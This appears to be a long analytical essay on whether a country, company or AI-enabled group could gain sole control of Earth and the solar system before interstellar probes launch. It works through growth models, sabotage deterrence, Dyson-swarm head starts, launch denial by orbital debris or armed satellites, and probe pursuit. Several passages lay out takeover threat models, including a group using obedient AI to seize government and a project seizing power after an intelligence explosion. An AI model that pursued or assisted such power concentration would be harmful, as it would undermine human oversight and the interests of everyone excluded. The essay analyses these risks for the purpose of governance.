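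Cutting off trade would still be expensive, because no country can make everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, already knows. In one of Davidson's examples, all countries temporarily lose two thirds of their output, which leaves their shares unchanged. If output doubles once a year, making up this loss takes about 19 months, which is a small part of a fifteen-year interval but about half of a three-year one. A leader might avoid most of the loss by separating its economy gradually, or by threatening to cut off trade unless it gets terms that preserve its lead.

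The least secure part of the model is the assumption that bigger economies grow faster. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) projects very fast growth without it. In that paper, an automated economy doubles about once a year, whatever its size. Two such economies using the same methods would keep the same relative size, so the leader's advantage would come from starting earlier. A two-year head start would give the leader four times the production of its rival, and a six-month head start only 1.4 times. If output doubled every month instead, a six-month head start would give 64 times.

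Binder's estimate leaves out new technology, though he expects it to transform production within a few doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that twice as many factories would produce more than twice the output if the larger population of AIs also found more efficient methods. So growth would probably speed up with size, as Davidson assumes. But the extra speed would come from discoveries, which rivals can copy.

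### Nine to one in ten years

A leader can also pull ahead simply by growing at a higher constant rate. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario presented as a recommendation, includes a plan to prevent this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the danger with an example. If the United States grows by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the American economy is nine times bigger after ten years. The example works if the two start out equal:

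(2.5 / 2)^10 = 1.25^10 ≈ 9.3

More generally, if the leader grows at rate g₁ and the rival at g₂, the time needed to reach a ratio of R to 1 from an equal start is

t = ln R / ln((1 + g₁) / (1 + g₂))

| Yearly growth, leader and rival | Years to 2:1 | Years to 9:1 | Years to 99:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 10 | 32 | 67 |
| 125% and 100% | 6 | 19 | 39 |
| 150% and 100% | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| 100% and 52% | 2.5 | 8 | 17 |
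| 300% and 100% | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Doubling every four weeks and every five weeks | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Ordinary policy could produce growth gaps this wide. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests everything would double about once a year, while one that reinvests half and consumes the rest would double every 20 months. These estimates give the row with 100 and 52 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian countries could outgrow democracies by sustaining higher savings rates or ignoring environmental rules. Even small gaps matter if they last. If the United States had grown half as fast as it did from 1950 to 2020, its economy would now be about as big as Germany's.

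The years in the table count from when both economies reach these growth rates, and reaching them takes time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more to double again. If the interval lasts 10 to 20 years, a leader growing at 150 percent against 100 percent reaches nine to one at about the time of the first launch. Growth of 125 percent against 100 percent is too slow. In an interval of two to five years, the leader needs a huge gap in growth rates or doubling times of weeks. In a long interval, a smaller gap is enough. Growth of 50 percent against 40 percent gives the leader nine to one in about 32 years, well before a launch fifty years out.

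Growth might also never get close to these rates. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a debate with a wide range of forecasts. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American output over ten years. At the high end are forecasts of more than 30 percent growth a year. If Acemoglu is right, no country or company will outgrow the rest of the world this way or build a self-replicating probe soon.

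An economic lead of nine to one also doesn't amount to control. The American economy is already about eight times the size of the British one, yet the United States does not govern Britain. In the example, China's economy grows about a thousandfold in the same ten years, which leaves China far more capable than any country today, though far behind the United States.

### Whether a company could do it

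Davidson also considers a single company that has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion worth of factories, robots and other productive capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the monopoly lasts nine more months, the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's, since nine doublings give $512 trillion.

Davidson originally thought this unlikely because he expected capital to double only about once a year after AGI. He later added that the calculation should start from the AI that exists after an intelligence explosion in software, which makes monthly doublings more plausible. A company would also find it easier than a country to refuse trades that help its competitors catch up. But its government would have to stand by while it built an industry larger than the rest of the world's, one it could convert to making weapons,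 and this is less believable than the growth rate.

### Copying, stealing and trade

The objection to his argument that Davidson finds most convincing is that those behind can copy the leader's discoveries instead of making their own. This is partly how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the last century. AI methods are hard to keep secret. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power to think with. Davidson believes this announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also copy a robot by buying one and taking it apart.

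Trade would spread the technology even if nobody stole it. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. Davidson imagines competing American companies selling their AI's advice to German manufacturers, which use it to build advanced robots with German machines. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies.

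A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks will mostly stop once AIs replace the human researchers, because a company without human staff has nobody for a foreign government to recruit, and its AIs may be easier to keep quiet than an industry of people. The commenter concludes that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong embargo.

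This answers the worry about human spies well, but the rest of the objection less well. A country that exports robots still reveals how they work, and one that exports nothing gives up the gains from trade. Stealing the AI itself would also do more damage than before, because a thief who copied it would get the leader's whole research staff at once.

The leader would therefore have to restrict its own businesses for years. Davidson suggests this might happen if a small group staged a coup, used obedient AI to run the government and the economy, and forbade any trade that helps rivals. He suggests it might also happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The second situation seems more likely, since the United States and its allies already have the necessary majority and have begun to restrict exports.

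If a bloc outgrows everyone else, some of its members might later form a smaller bloc and outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. A shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away. Without any of these, the dominant bloc would be an alliance whose members still have separate governments and possibly separate plans for space. It would be a singleton only if it could make and enforce a single decision about those plans.

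### Nuclear weapons

An economic lead doesn't remove rivals' nuclear weapons. A leader far ahead in everything else could win most conflicts but would still have to think hard before attacking another nuclear power's launch sites.

Some analysts expect superintelligence to break nuclear deterrence by locating submarines and mobile missiles, or by making missile defence nearly perfect. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, as Rendall and colleagues report. He argues that countries could defeat such efforts with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues are unsure, and compare humans speculating about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

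The comparison is fair if one side has superintelligence and the other does not. It fits outgrowth less well, because there the weaker side also has advanced AI and a growing industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that nuclear arsenals could grow along with industry. A country whose economy had grown a thousandfold could build far more warheads and more submarines to hide them in. Seizure therefore has to come early, while the leader's technology is much better than everyone else's, or rely on technology that the others can't copy in time.

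A threatened country might also attack first. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it would: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not end the rival's programme, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. War over research that looks harmless is also hard to imagine. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if it saw its rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion. Rivals who were being outgrown slowly would see no such sudden change, and slow growth breaks no international norm.

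### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals could disable the leader's AI project without going to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect others to sabotage its project before it succeeds, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They think states would behave this way by default, and they want governments to turn it into an orderly system of deterrence with clear warnings, gradual escalation and inspections.

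Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from mutual assured destruction, in which states threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's AI project before the rival has the dangerous capability, so it doesn't need to survive a first strike or even admit what it did. The threat is credible because advanced AI currently depends on huge, costly data centres and fragile supply chains, which would take years to secure against a determined state.

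Critics have disputed nearly every part of this, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to several of them in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that any state would get a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state whose AI did all its own research might turn a lead of months into an overwhelming advantage. David Abecassis objects that this could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most projections, and that inspections could support earlier warnings.

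Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, raise an objection that is harder to answer. They argue that a state loses as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still slow the state down, because protecting a project takes resources away from research, and that a state that protected its project while refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. They argue that states would give up a bid for dominance if they expected a strong enough response. Sabotage can therefore delay a project, but a determined leader with a well-protected project could still win.

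Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that deterrence works only if the important governments already believe in it. Deterrence is also likely to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms keep changing what a rival has to watch for. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly accept this and want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

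Successful sabotage would make conquest less likely but wouldn't create another route to a singleton. If it delays transformative AI for everyone, the interval starts later but doesn't get any longer. If it only keeps the leading powers level, several of them will be able to launch probes at about the same time. Deterrence helps unification only if the powers use the extra time to agree on common rules.

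### Dominance without control of launches

A leader that wins on Earth doesn't have a singleton unless it also controls who leaves. Suppose the weaker country in the nine-to-one example starts with five terawatts, a quarter of the present world energy supply, and its supply grows as fast as its economy. After ten years it has about 5,000 terawatts. Launching the 35-tonne fission probe at half the speed of light would take nine months of the present world energy supply, and this country could supply that much energy in about a day. It would still need a working replicator and a launcher, but neither depends on its size relative to the United States.

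The leader would therefore have to find every launcher that could send a probe out of the solar system, including those of its own companies and allies, and be able to block its use. A leader that had disarmed everyone else could do this with inspectors. One that had only outgrown its rivals would have to threaten nuclear powers, unless it first used its lead to claim most of the Sun's energy.

A government project that seizes power after a very fast intelligence explosion is the conqueror most likely to succeed before the first probes launch. The seizure could take only months, and it could give the project control of launches along with everything else. Outgrowing rivals is safer for the leader but gives them years of warning, during which they become richer and better able to leave the solar system.

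## A race to capture the Sun's energy

Even if no country or company dominates Earth, one of them might still gain control of the solar system. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that this could happen if somebody starts building a Dyson swarm well before everyone else. The owner of even a partial swarm might have enough energy to stop others from leaving for other stars, and would then be a singleton.

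Stone divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages. Rivals first compete for Earth, using the most powerful AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody wins, they compete for the Sun's energy, and if nobody wins that, for the galaxy. He guesses that the outcome is about 70 percent settled in the first stage, 30 percent in the second and hardly at all in the third, because by then there would be too many independent powers competing for one to dominate.

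The 30 percent figure implies that if Earth stays divided, the contest for the Sun's energy will almost certainly settle the question. That is a bold claim, even though Stone allows that rivals might settle it by agreeing on a plan.

### What a head start is worth

The collectors in a swarm power the mining that supplies material for more collectors, so the swarm grows faster as it gets larger. Stone reworked Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan to mine Mercury, but thinks builders would more likely mine metal-rich asteroids. By his figures, the area of the collectors grows about 80-fold in the first four years and 150-fold in five. A rival who starts four years late with the same methods would have to begin with 80 times as many collectors as the first builder did to catch up. In his example, the first builder spends $500 million and the rival has to spend $40 billion.

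If an area grows M-fold in a time t, its average doubling time is

D = t × ln 2 / ln M

This gives 7.6 months for Stone's four-year figure and 8.3 months for his five-year figure, or about eight months. Armstrong and Sandberg's own assumptions imply eight and a half. (Growth from 80-fold to 150-fold is a little less than one doubling in the fifth year, so Stone's swarm doesn't grow at a perfectly steady rate.)

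If two builders start with equal investments and grow at the same steady rate, a head start of L gives the first builder a lead of

r = 2^(L/D)

The first builder keeps this lead, r, until the two swarms together capture all the Sun's light, and ends up with a share of r / (1 + r) of that light. The table shows the lead, with the final share in brackets.

| Head start | Doubling every year | Doubling every eight months | Doubling every month |
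|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 to 1 (59%) | 1.7 to 1 (63%) | 64 to 1 (98%) |
| 1 year | 2 to 1 (67%) | 2.8 to 1 (74%) | 4,096 to 1 (over 99.9%) |
| 2 years | 4 to 1 (80%) | 8 to 1 (89%) | 17 million to 1 (over 99.9%) |
| 4 years | 16 to 1 (94%) | 64 to 1 (98%) | 280 trillion to 1 (over 99.9%) |

A late starter has two ways to make up ground. It may be richer by then. If the economy on Earth doubles every year, the rival is 16 times wealthier after four years, and $40 billion is no harder to find than $2.5 billion was at the start. It may also have better machines. If the leader's swarm doubles every D₁ months and the rival's every D₂, the rival catches up after

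t = L × D₂ / (D₁ − D₂)

If a rival doubled its collectors every four months and the leader every eight, the rival would erase a four-year lead in four years. Stone accepts that technology and building speed matter as well as the starting date. They matter more if the late starter can study what the leader did.

### Whether rivals would wait

One commenter on Stone's argument agrees that a one-year lead would be decisive but concludes that no such lead will appear, because nobody would give a rival that advantage. The technology for self-replicating industry in space would also work on Earth, and everyone who had it would be racing to grow as fast as possible. Waiting a year to start would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century.

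This objection is strong at Stone's own growth rate. If swarms double every eight months, a builder needs a head start of just over two years to reach a nine-to-one advantage over its rival. A six-month lead leaves the rival with more than a third of the Sun's output, so both would be great powers. But if swarms double every month, a three-month lead is enough for an eight-to-one advantage, and a budget dispute could easily delay a government that long.

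Stone replies that the first builder need not be the strongest power on Earth. A weaker country might put its money into space while its rivals spend theirs on growth or defence at home. It might also own more mining equipment in space, make an investment that others consider reckless, or build slowly and secretly until it is too far ahead to catch. He says all the economic power on Earth could not compete with a completed swarm, but he would still fear a superintelligence on Earth if he had only human-level AI to run the swarm.

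### Whether growth on Earth settles the matter first

Another commenter suspects that Earth has enough room for growth to produce a winner before anyone needs to leave. This depends on whether bigger economies grow faster. Industry on Earth can double about twelve times before waste heat becomes intolerable. If bigger economies do grow faster, as in Tom Davidson's model, a bloc with even a small majority of world output would have nearly all of it by then, so the contest would end on Earth. If all economies double at the same rate, the rivals reach the heat limit together, and only the first to get into space can keep growing.

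A swarm's potential is certainly far greater. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts. A swarm that captured one thousandth of that would collect 3.8 × 10^23 watts, which is 19 billion times the 20 terawatts that humanity uses today and about two million times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Converting the light into useful power would lose much of it, but the difference would still be enormous.

How soon the swarm would outgrow Earth matters more here than its final size. Suppose a builder starts with one square kilometre of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun and doubles the area every eight months.

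| Sunlight collected | Doublings | Years from the start |
|---|---|---|
| As much as humanity's present energy use | 11 | 7 |
| As much as all the sunlight that reaches Earth | 24 | 16 |
| One thousandth of the Sun's output | 45 | 30 |
| All of the Sun's output | 55 | 37 |

After about 16 years, the swarm would collect more energy than industry on Earth could ever use, while still being less than a billionth of its final size. Stone expects the full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years to build, though he calls this a subjective opinion. He thinks construction could begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives.

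If the interval between transformative AI and the first launch lasts 10 to 20 years, 16 years is probably too long, because the builders would also need several years to develop the first collectors. A rival could launch a probe with energy from Earth before the swarm's owner was strong enough to forbid it. In an interval of 50 years the owner would have decades to spare. Faster replication would help the swarm's owner a great deal, since 24 doublings at one a month take two years, but it would probably bring the first launch forward too. (Stone thinks a builder who stays near the Sun would beat one who heads straight for another star.)

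To form a singleton, the leader would also have to turn its energy into control over others. Stone suggests that it could destroy a rival's swarm with lasers or high-speed projectiles, though he admits it is unclear exactly how. For the first several years, the leader's own swarm would produce less power than Earth, and the leader would still have a capital city or head office on Earth. Other governments could threaten that city or office long before the swarm could protect it.

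### Secrecy, shade and asteroids

Secrecy would give the first builder more time. Stone imagines a builder who poses as an asteroid-mining company. Its collectors would be about a millimetre thick, so they would be hard to see edge-on with telescopes on Earth. The builder could also work on the far side of the Sun, or keep the collectors near an asteroid and say they power the mine. Stone gives this only about a 20 percent chance of working, and even then not for long.

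Even that may be generous. One reader of his argument points out that most of the technology doesn't exist yet, and that the people developing its parts work separately and are short of money. The reader likens the gap between their research and a self-replicating factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery factory. A research programme bigger than Apollo might close that gap, but nobody could run one discreetly. AI weakens this objection because it could do the research with fewer people, but somebody would still have to launch the equipment. By the time the swarm outproduced Earth, its collectors would cover about 19 million square kilometres, more than the area of Russia.

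Stone also worries that several owners could not share the Sun peacefully. Anyone can shade a rival's collectors by building closer to the Sun, and the rival can respond by building closer still. This race would end only when the collectors melted or became too hard to cool. The owner with the best design might then capture all of the Sun's energy.

But whoever starts first may not have the best design. The area needed to catch all the Sun's light is proportional to the square of the distance from it. At a tenth of Earth's distance, a builder needs about a fifteenth of the area required at Mercury's distance, which saves almost four doublings, or two and a half years at Stone's rate. A latecomer with better materials could use this to get in front of the leader. However, a flat plate that close to the Sun that absorbed all the light and radiated from both sides would reach about 770°C, well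 above the melting point of aluminium, though mirrors would stay cooler.

Prior control of asteroids is the most believable of the advantages Stone lists. In his scenario, transformative AI arrives in 2030, countries build bases on the Moon, and one or two companies dominate asteroid mining. One of these companies then uses its mines to make solar panels, which power more mines. Its equipment and claims to asteroids give it a lead of about five years, and nobody catches up.

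A company could keep rivals away from the most convenient asteroids, but keeping them away from all the others, the Moon and Mercury would be harder. Asteroids could easily supply enough material for a thousandth of a full swarm. But the whole asteroid belt, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would make a layer only about a hundredth of a millimetre thick. Stone believes that asteroids contain more than enough material for a full swarm, but the collectors Stone describes are a hundred times thicker than that layer. Capturing all the Sun's energy at that distance would require much thinner collectors or material from a planet.

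### Closing the way off Earth

The first builder would be safer if nobody else could leave Earth. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Fin Moorhouse asks whether somebody could prevent launches by filling low orbits with debris. The debris would obstruct rockets, while machines already beyond it could keep growing.

The number of fatal collisions a rocket should expect on its way out is

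E = n × σ × v × T

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ the area the rocket presents to them, v their speed relative to it, and T the time it spends among them. The rocket's chance of getting through is e^(−E). A rocket crosses the danger zone in about eight minutes, so Moorhouse estimates that at today's level of debris one launch in two million would end in a collision. Accidents alone are unlikely to raise this risk enough to block launches. Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which debris from colliding satellites causes further collisions, could make low orbits almost unusable. But even under very pessimistic assumptions, 78 percent of rockets only passing through would survive.

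Deliberate debris could be much worse. In Moorhouse's worst case, someone releases dense pellets a millimetre across and every hit destroys the rocket. About 59,000 tonnes of pellets would then cause ten collisions per launch on average, and it would take some 15,000 launches for an even chance of one getting through. (Moorhouse gives a tenth of this mass because of an error in converting kilograms to tonnes.) The 59,000 tonnes is about four times the mass of everything humans now have in orbit and would fill almost 400 of SpaceX's Starship rockets, at 150 tonnes each. Launching the pellets at $1,000 per kilogram would cost about $59 billion.

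Moorhouse expects that a real attempt might need 10 to 1,000 times that mass, because pellets would vary in size and many hits would do little harm. Rockets could also carry shields, in which a thin outer sheet shatters each pellet and a thicker wall behind it absorbs the fragments. The pellets would gradually fall back to Earth, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them.

Politics would be another obstacle. Launch sites are hard to hide and easy to sabotage, and other countries could send up their own machines before the attacker could block their launches. Those machines would only have to delay the attacker. A power that could hold off the rest of the world during hundreds of launches might as well take over the world directly.

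A base on the Moon would be harder to attack, and launching from there takes much less energy. But dust launched from the Moon toward Earth would swing past and return to where it came from unless something slowed it into a low orbit. Loose grains can't steer, so the builder would need hundreds of spacecraft to carry them, and the advantage over launching from Earth mostly disappears. Using Earth's atmosphere to slow the spacecraft might take three to six months, which would give others time to react.

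There may be better ways than debris to stop launches. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* mentions that armed forces very likely already think about how to destroy missiles just after launch. A commenter on the LessWrong copy proposes a dense grid of satellites armed with lasers or interceptors, which would have the advantage of firing down at rockets that were still climbing. This looks more useful to a would-be singleton than debris, because armed satellites could let friendly rockets through and could stop interstellar probes as well as mining equipment. However, the satellites would have to survive attacks from every country they threatened.

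### Space industry in 2026

Nobody is close to building a swarm, but launch capacity is growing quickly. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released satellites there, as Wall (2026) reported in *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*. On 14 November, SpaceX caught the vehicle as it returned from orbit, according to Jewett (2026) in *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*. If SpaceX can reuse the whole rocket often, those who start late in space will be able to catch up more easily. At $1,000 per kilogram, the $40 billion in Stone's example would launch 40,000 tonnes. That is about twenty times the payload the world put into orbit in 2024, but launching it would take fewer than 270 Starship flights.

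SpaceX connects its plans with a Dyson swarm. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company describing a million satellites as the "first step" towards a civilisation "that can harness the Sun's full power". The FCC, which licenses American satellites, approved the plan in November. According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, SpaceX must start deploying the satellites by November 2033, with 10 percent in orbit by 2035 and half by November 2038. The company now has more than 11,000 in orbit.

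The new satellites, called Starmind, will run AI in orbit on solar power. Each will be 70 to 75 metres in size, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) describes the computing platform that Nvidia announced for the satellites on 1 December. Chinese state media have announced plans for AI data centres in space within five years. Google is also researching computing in orbit through Project Suncatcher.

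A million Starmind satellites would be tiny compared with a swarm. Even if each were a solid square 75 metres on a side, together they would catch less than 8 terawatts of sunlight, about 45 doublings short of the Sun's full output. The feedback that makes a head start valuable also requires mines and factories in space, whereas these satellites would be built on Earth.

Asteroid mining is much less advanced. Companies such as AstroForge and Karman+ have raised tens of millions of dollars, which is very little for heavy industry. Japan's Hayabusa2 brought back about 5 grams of asteroid material, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx about 120 grams. Today's launch companies have a clear lead in getting equipment off Earth, but nobody has much of a lead in using material mined in space to build more equipment, which is where growth would compound.

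### What the law allows

Space law would do little to stop a company from building a swarm. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on claiming territory covers asteroids, but lawyers disagree about whether it also bans mining them for profit. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they extract. The Artemis Accords, principles that the United States drew up with its partners, also permit extraction and provide for "safety zones" around each operator's site. Critics think these zones could become territorial claims in practice, which would help whoever mined first.

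Spacecraft such as NASA's Parker Solar Probe already collect sunlight near the Sun without legal difficulty. Stone concludes that every step towards a swarm, from mining to building collectors to gathering the light, has a legal precedent, and that using a swarm to seize power is currently "completely legal". This goes a little too far, because deliberately shading a rival's collectors would probably break the treaty, which requires countries to show due regard for one another's interests and makes them responsible for their companies. But no court could order the collectors casting the shade to be moved. The treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit but not lasers or ordinary interceptors, so it would not clearly rule out a grid of armed satellites.

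National licences have more force. SpaceX asked the FCC to waive its usual deployment deadlines, but the FCC set deadlines anyway. The agency also requires SpaceX to report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and taken out of service. Similar reports on mines and factories in space would make a secret swarm much harder to build, at least for a company whose government wanted to know. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer, told Newsweek that national licensing is not enough for projects that affect everyone, and that they need coordination through the United Nations and perhaps new international rules.

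## A rival who launches early, and whether the probe can be caught

A faction losing the contest for the Sun's energy could immediately send a probe to another star. This would prevent a singleton only if no one could catch the probe. A slow probe can be caught for decades after it leaves, but a fast one may become impossible to catch within a few years, or even weeks.

### Two ways to aim for the galaxy

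Stone imagines two actors around 2040 who both want to settle the galaxy. The first sends a spacecraft straight to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, to mine asteroids and build a Dyson swarm there. The second builds a swarm around the Sun and uses its power to send probes to thousands of stars. Stone expects the second to win, because its plan takes less to start, gets probes across the galaxy sooner and is harder to disrupt.

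The first actor has no swarm, so it would probably have to push its spacecraft with lasers on Earth or in orbit. The second actor could interfere with those lasers. Early interference would leave the spacecraft slower than planned. If the first actor also relied on lasers for braking, later interference would make the spacecraft fly past Alpha Centauri. A rocket would avoid this problem, but Stone thinks it would be very hard to get one there in much less than 100 years. The second actor would then have most of a century to build its swarm and overtake the rocket.

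Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, models a contest that a group can also win by gathering energy before it launches. One group has 80 percent of a solar system's resources and sends probes at 0.83c to a destination 200 light-years away, where they arrive after 240 years. Its poorer rival can reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years. But if the rival first claims resources nearby and then uses them all for a single fast trip, it can arrive after 214 years. The rival loses if it gathers for less than 7 years, which yields too little, or for more than 40, which gives the first group too long a lead. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby resources itself.

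Stone's conclusion relies heavily on the first probe being slow. Armstrong and Sandberg's 20-kilogram fusion probe would reach the nearest star in eight and a half years. It carries what it needs to slow down, and an economy without a Dyson swarm could supply the energy to launch it.

Stone also considers only who would come to dominate the galaxy. But by Bostrom's definition, the second actor has not formed a singleton if the first survives as an independent power, even if only at Alpha Centauri.

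### When waiting gets a traveller there sooner

In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", a crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds people already living there, because faster ships left later and overtook them. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out how long a traveller should wait to avoid this. Suppose top speed doubles every h years and the trip would take τ₀ years at today's speed. Someone who leaves t years from now arrives after a total of

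t + τ₀ / 2^(t/h)

Waiting a year is worthwhile if it shortens the trip by more than a year. The total of waiting and travel time is smallest when the trip takes h / ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's answer for a star six light-years away. If growth continues at about 1.4 percent a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, and the trip will then take 145 years.

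Faster growth in travel speed brings the best departure date much closer. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, finds that the top speed of vehicles has doubled about every 15 years since an early steam locomotive of 1804. At that rate, waiting for a faster craft stops making sense once a trip takes about 22 years or less, which for Alpha Centauri means a speed of about 0.2c. Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) doubted the trend because horses could already outrun that locomotive and spacecraft leaving Earth have hardly become faster since the 1960s.

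Transformative AI would make the historical trend a poor guide anyway. If the energy available for a launch doubled every year, Heller's relativistic formula would put the threshold for the nearest star at about 0.76c, and monthly doubling would raise it to about 0.98c. A patient launcher would therefore wait until its probes were very fast, provided that brakes and shielding improved as quickly as the energy supply.

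Sandberg argues that if two technologically mature groups race from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources wins, because it can send the same probes to the same stars at higher speed. The richer group can wait for better technology, but the poorer group loses if both wait, so it has a reason to launch early and in secret.

### How late a pursuer can leave

Suppose the first probe flies at speed v₁ to a star at distance d, and a pursuer leaves a time T later at speed v₂. The probe arrives after d/v₁ and the pursuer after T + d/v₂, so the pursuer gets there first if

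T < d × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

T is in years when d is in light-years and speeds are fractions of c. The table shows the longest delay that still lets the pursuer win. The nearest star is 4.25 light-years away, and the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across.

| First probe and pursuer | 4.25 light-years | 100 light-years | 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c and 0.5c | 34 years | 800 years | 800,000 years |
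| 0.5c and 0.8c | 3.2 years | 75 years | 75,000 years |
| 0.8c and 0.99c | 1 year | 24 years | 24,000 years |
| 0.99c and 0.999c | 14 days | 11 months | 910 years |

Nothing travels faster than light, so a pursuer must leave within d × (1/v₁ − 1) years of the probe's launch to reach the star before it, where d is the distance in light-years and v₁ is the probe's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. For the nearest star, this limit is 38 years for a probe at 0.1c, four and a quarter years at 0.5c, and 16 days at 0.99c. The same limit applies to a radio command not to settle, if the probe still accepts commands.

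The deadline for a singleton therefore depends on the speed of the first probes as well as their launch date. A government that discovers a launch at 0.1c has decades to design a faster probe. After a launch at 0.5c it needs one within a few years, and after a launch at 0.99c it practically needs one ready to launch. A commenter on Stone's essay about interstellar travel likewise says that good governance should be in place before anyone can build self-replicating probes that fly faster than 0.5c.

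These numbers also limit Stone's argument. At his growth rate, a swarm takes about 16 years to collect more energy than industry on Earth could ever use. If the second actor waited that long before giving chase, it could never beat a probe that had left at the start and travelled faster than about 0.21c. To beat such a probe, it would have to launch its pursuer much earlier, with energy from Earth.

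A head start matters less over greater distances, because the delay that a faster probe can make up grows in proportion to the distance. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed advantage of one billionth of c makes up for a year's delay. An early launcher might therefore reach the nearest star first but be overtaken on the way to most of the galaxy. However, the calculation assumes that the early probe flies the whole way at its original speed. If it stopped at a nearby star, built an industry there and launched faster probes, the later launcher's advantage would shrink.

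A later probe might also win with a better design. *Relativistic Colonization* describes probes that gather material and copy themselves in flight, so that they arrive throughout a galaxy at once. An ordinary probe launched up to ten thousand years earlier would land at one star and still be spreading from there when the later probes arrived. A reader objected that the probes would have to accelerate everything they collected to their own speed, which takes a huge amount of energy.

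### What limits the speed

If the first probe already flies as fast as any probe can, nobody who leaves later can overtake it. Sandberg looks at several limits, and energy is one of the weaker ones for a mature civilisation. If a civilisation could turn matter completely into energy, and used a fraction f of its mass to build probes and the rest to launch them, they would fly at

v = c × √(1 − f²)

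Even an even split between probes and energy would give 0.87c.

The thin gas between the stars is a more serious limit. For a probe travelling at 0.87c, it heats the front with about 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than thirty times the intensity of sunlight at Earth. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c. The 0.999c pursuer in the table would therefore have to be long and thin, so that it met less gas and had more surface to radiate the heat.

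Heavier probes can survive dust impacts at higher speeds. Sandberg assumes that a grain destroys a probe if the impact energy exceeds the energy of the bonds holding the probe's material together. For a 2.5-microgram grain, his formula gives a maximum speed of about 0.6c for a one-kilogram probe made of something as strong as diamond, and nearly 0.99c for a 20-kilogram one. The danger is small on a short trip, and a pursuer with ample resources can reduce it further by using thicker shields or sending several probes.

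Braking is probably the hardest limit for a pursuer meant to stay at the star. Armstrong and Sandberg's formula gives a fusion probe a mass of more than a billion tonnes at 0.99c, compared with 20 kilograms at 0.5c, so the pursuer would need antimatter or some way to brake without fuel. It would also have to brake hard, because a probe slowing from 0.99c at the strength of Earth's gravity would need almost six light-years to stop, farther than the nearest star. A contest between probes at 0.99c and 0.999c is therefore unlikely in the first years of interstellar travel, so the upper rows of the table are a better guide.

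If both sides' probes reach the speed limit, extra resources can't make them any faster. Sandberg expects launching to become a gamble then, since each side can only hope that its own probe survives and its rival's fails. The weaker side might then launch probes that will probably break down on the way.

### Passing the probe and stopping it

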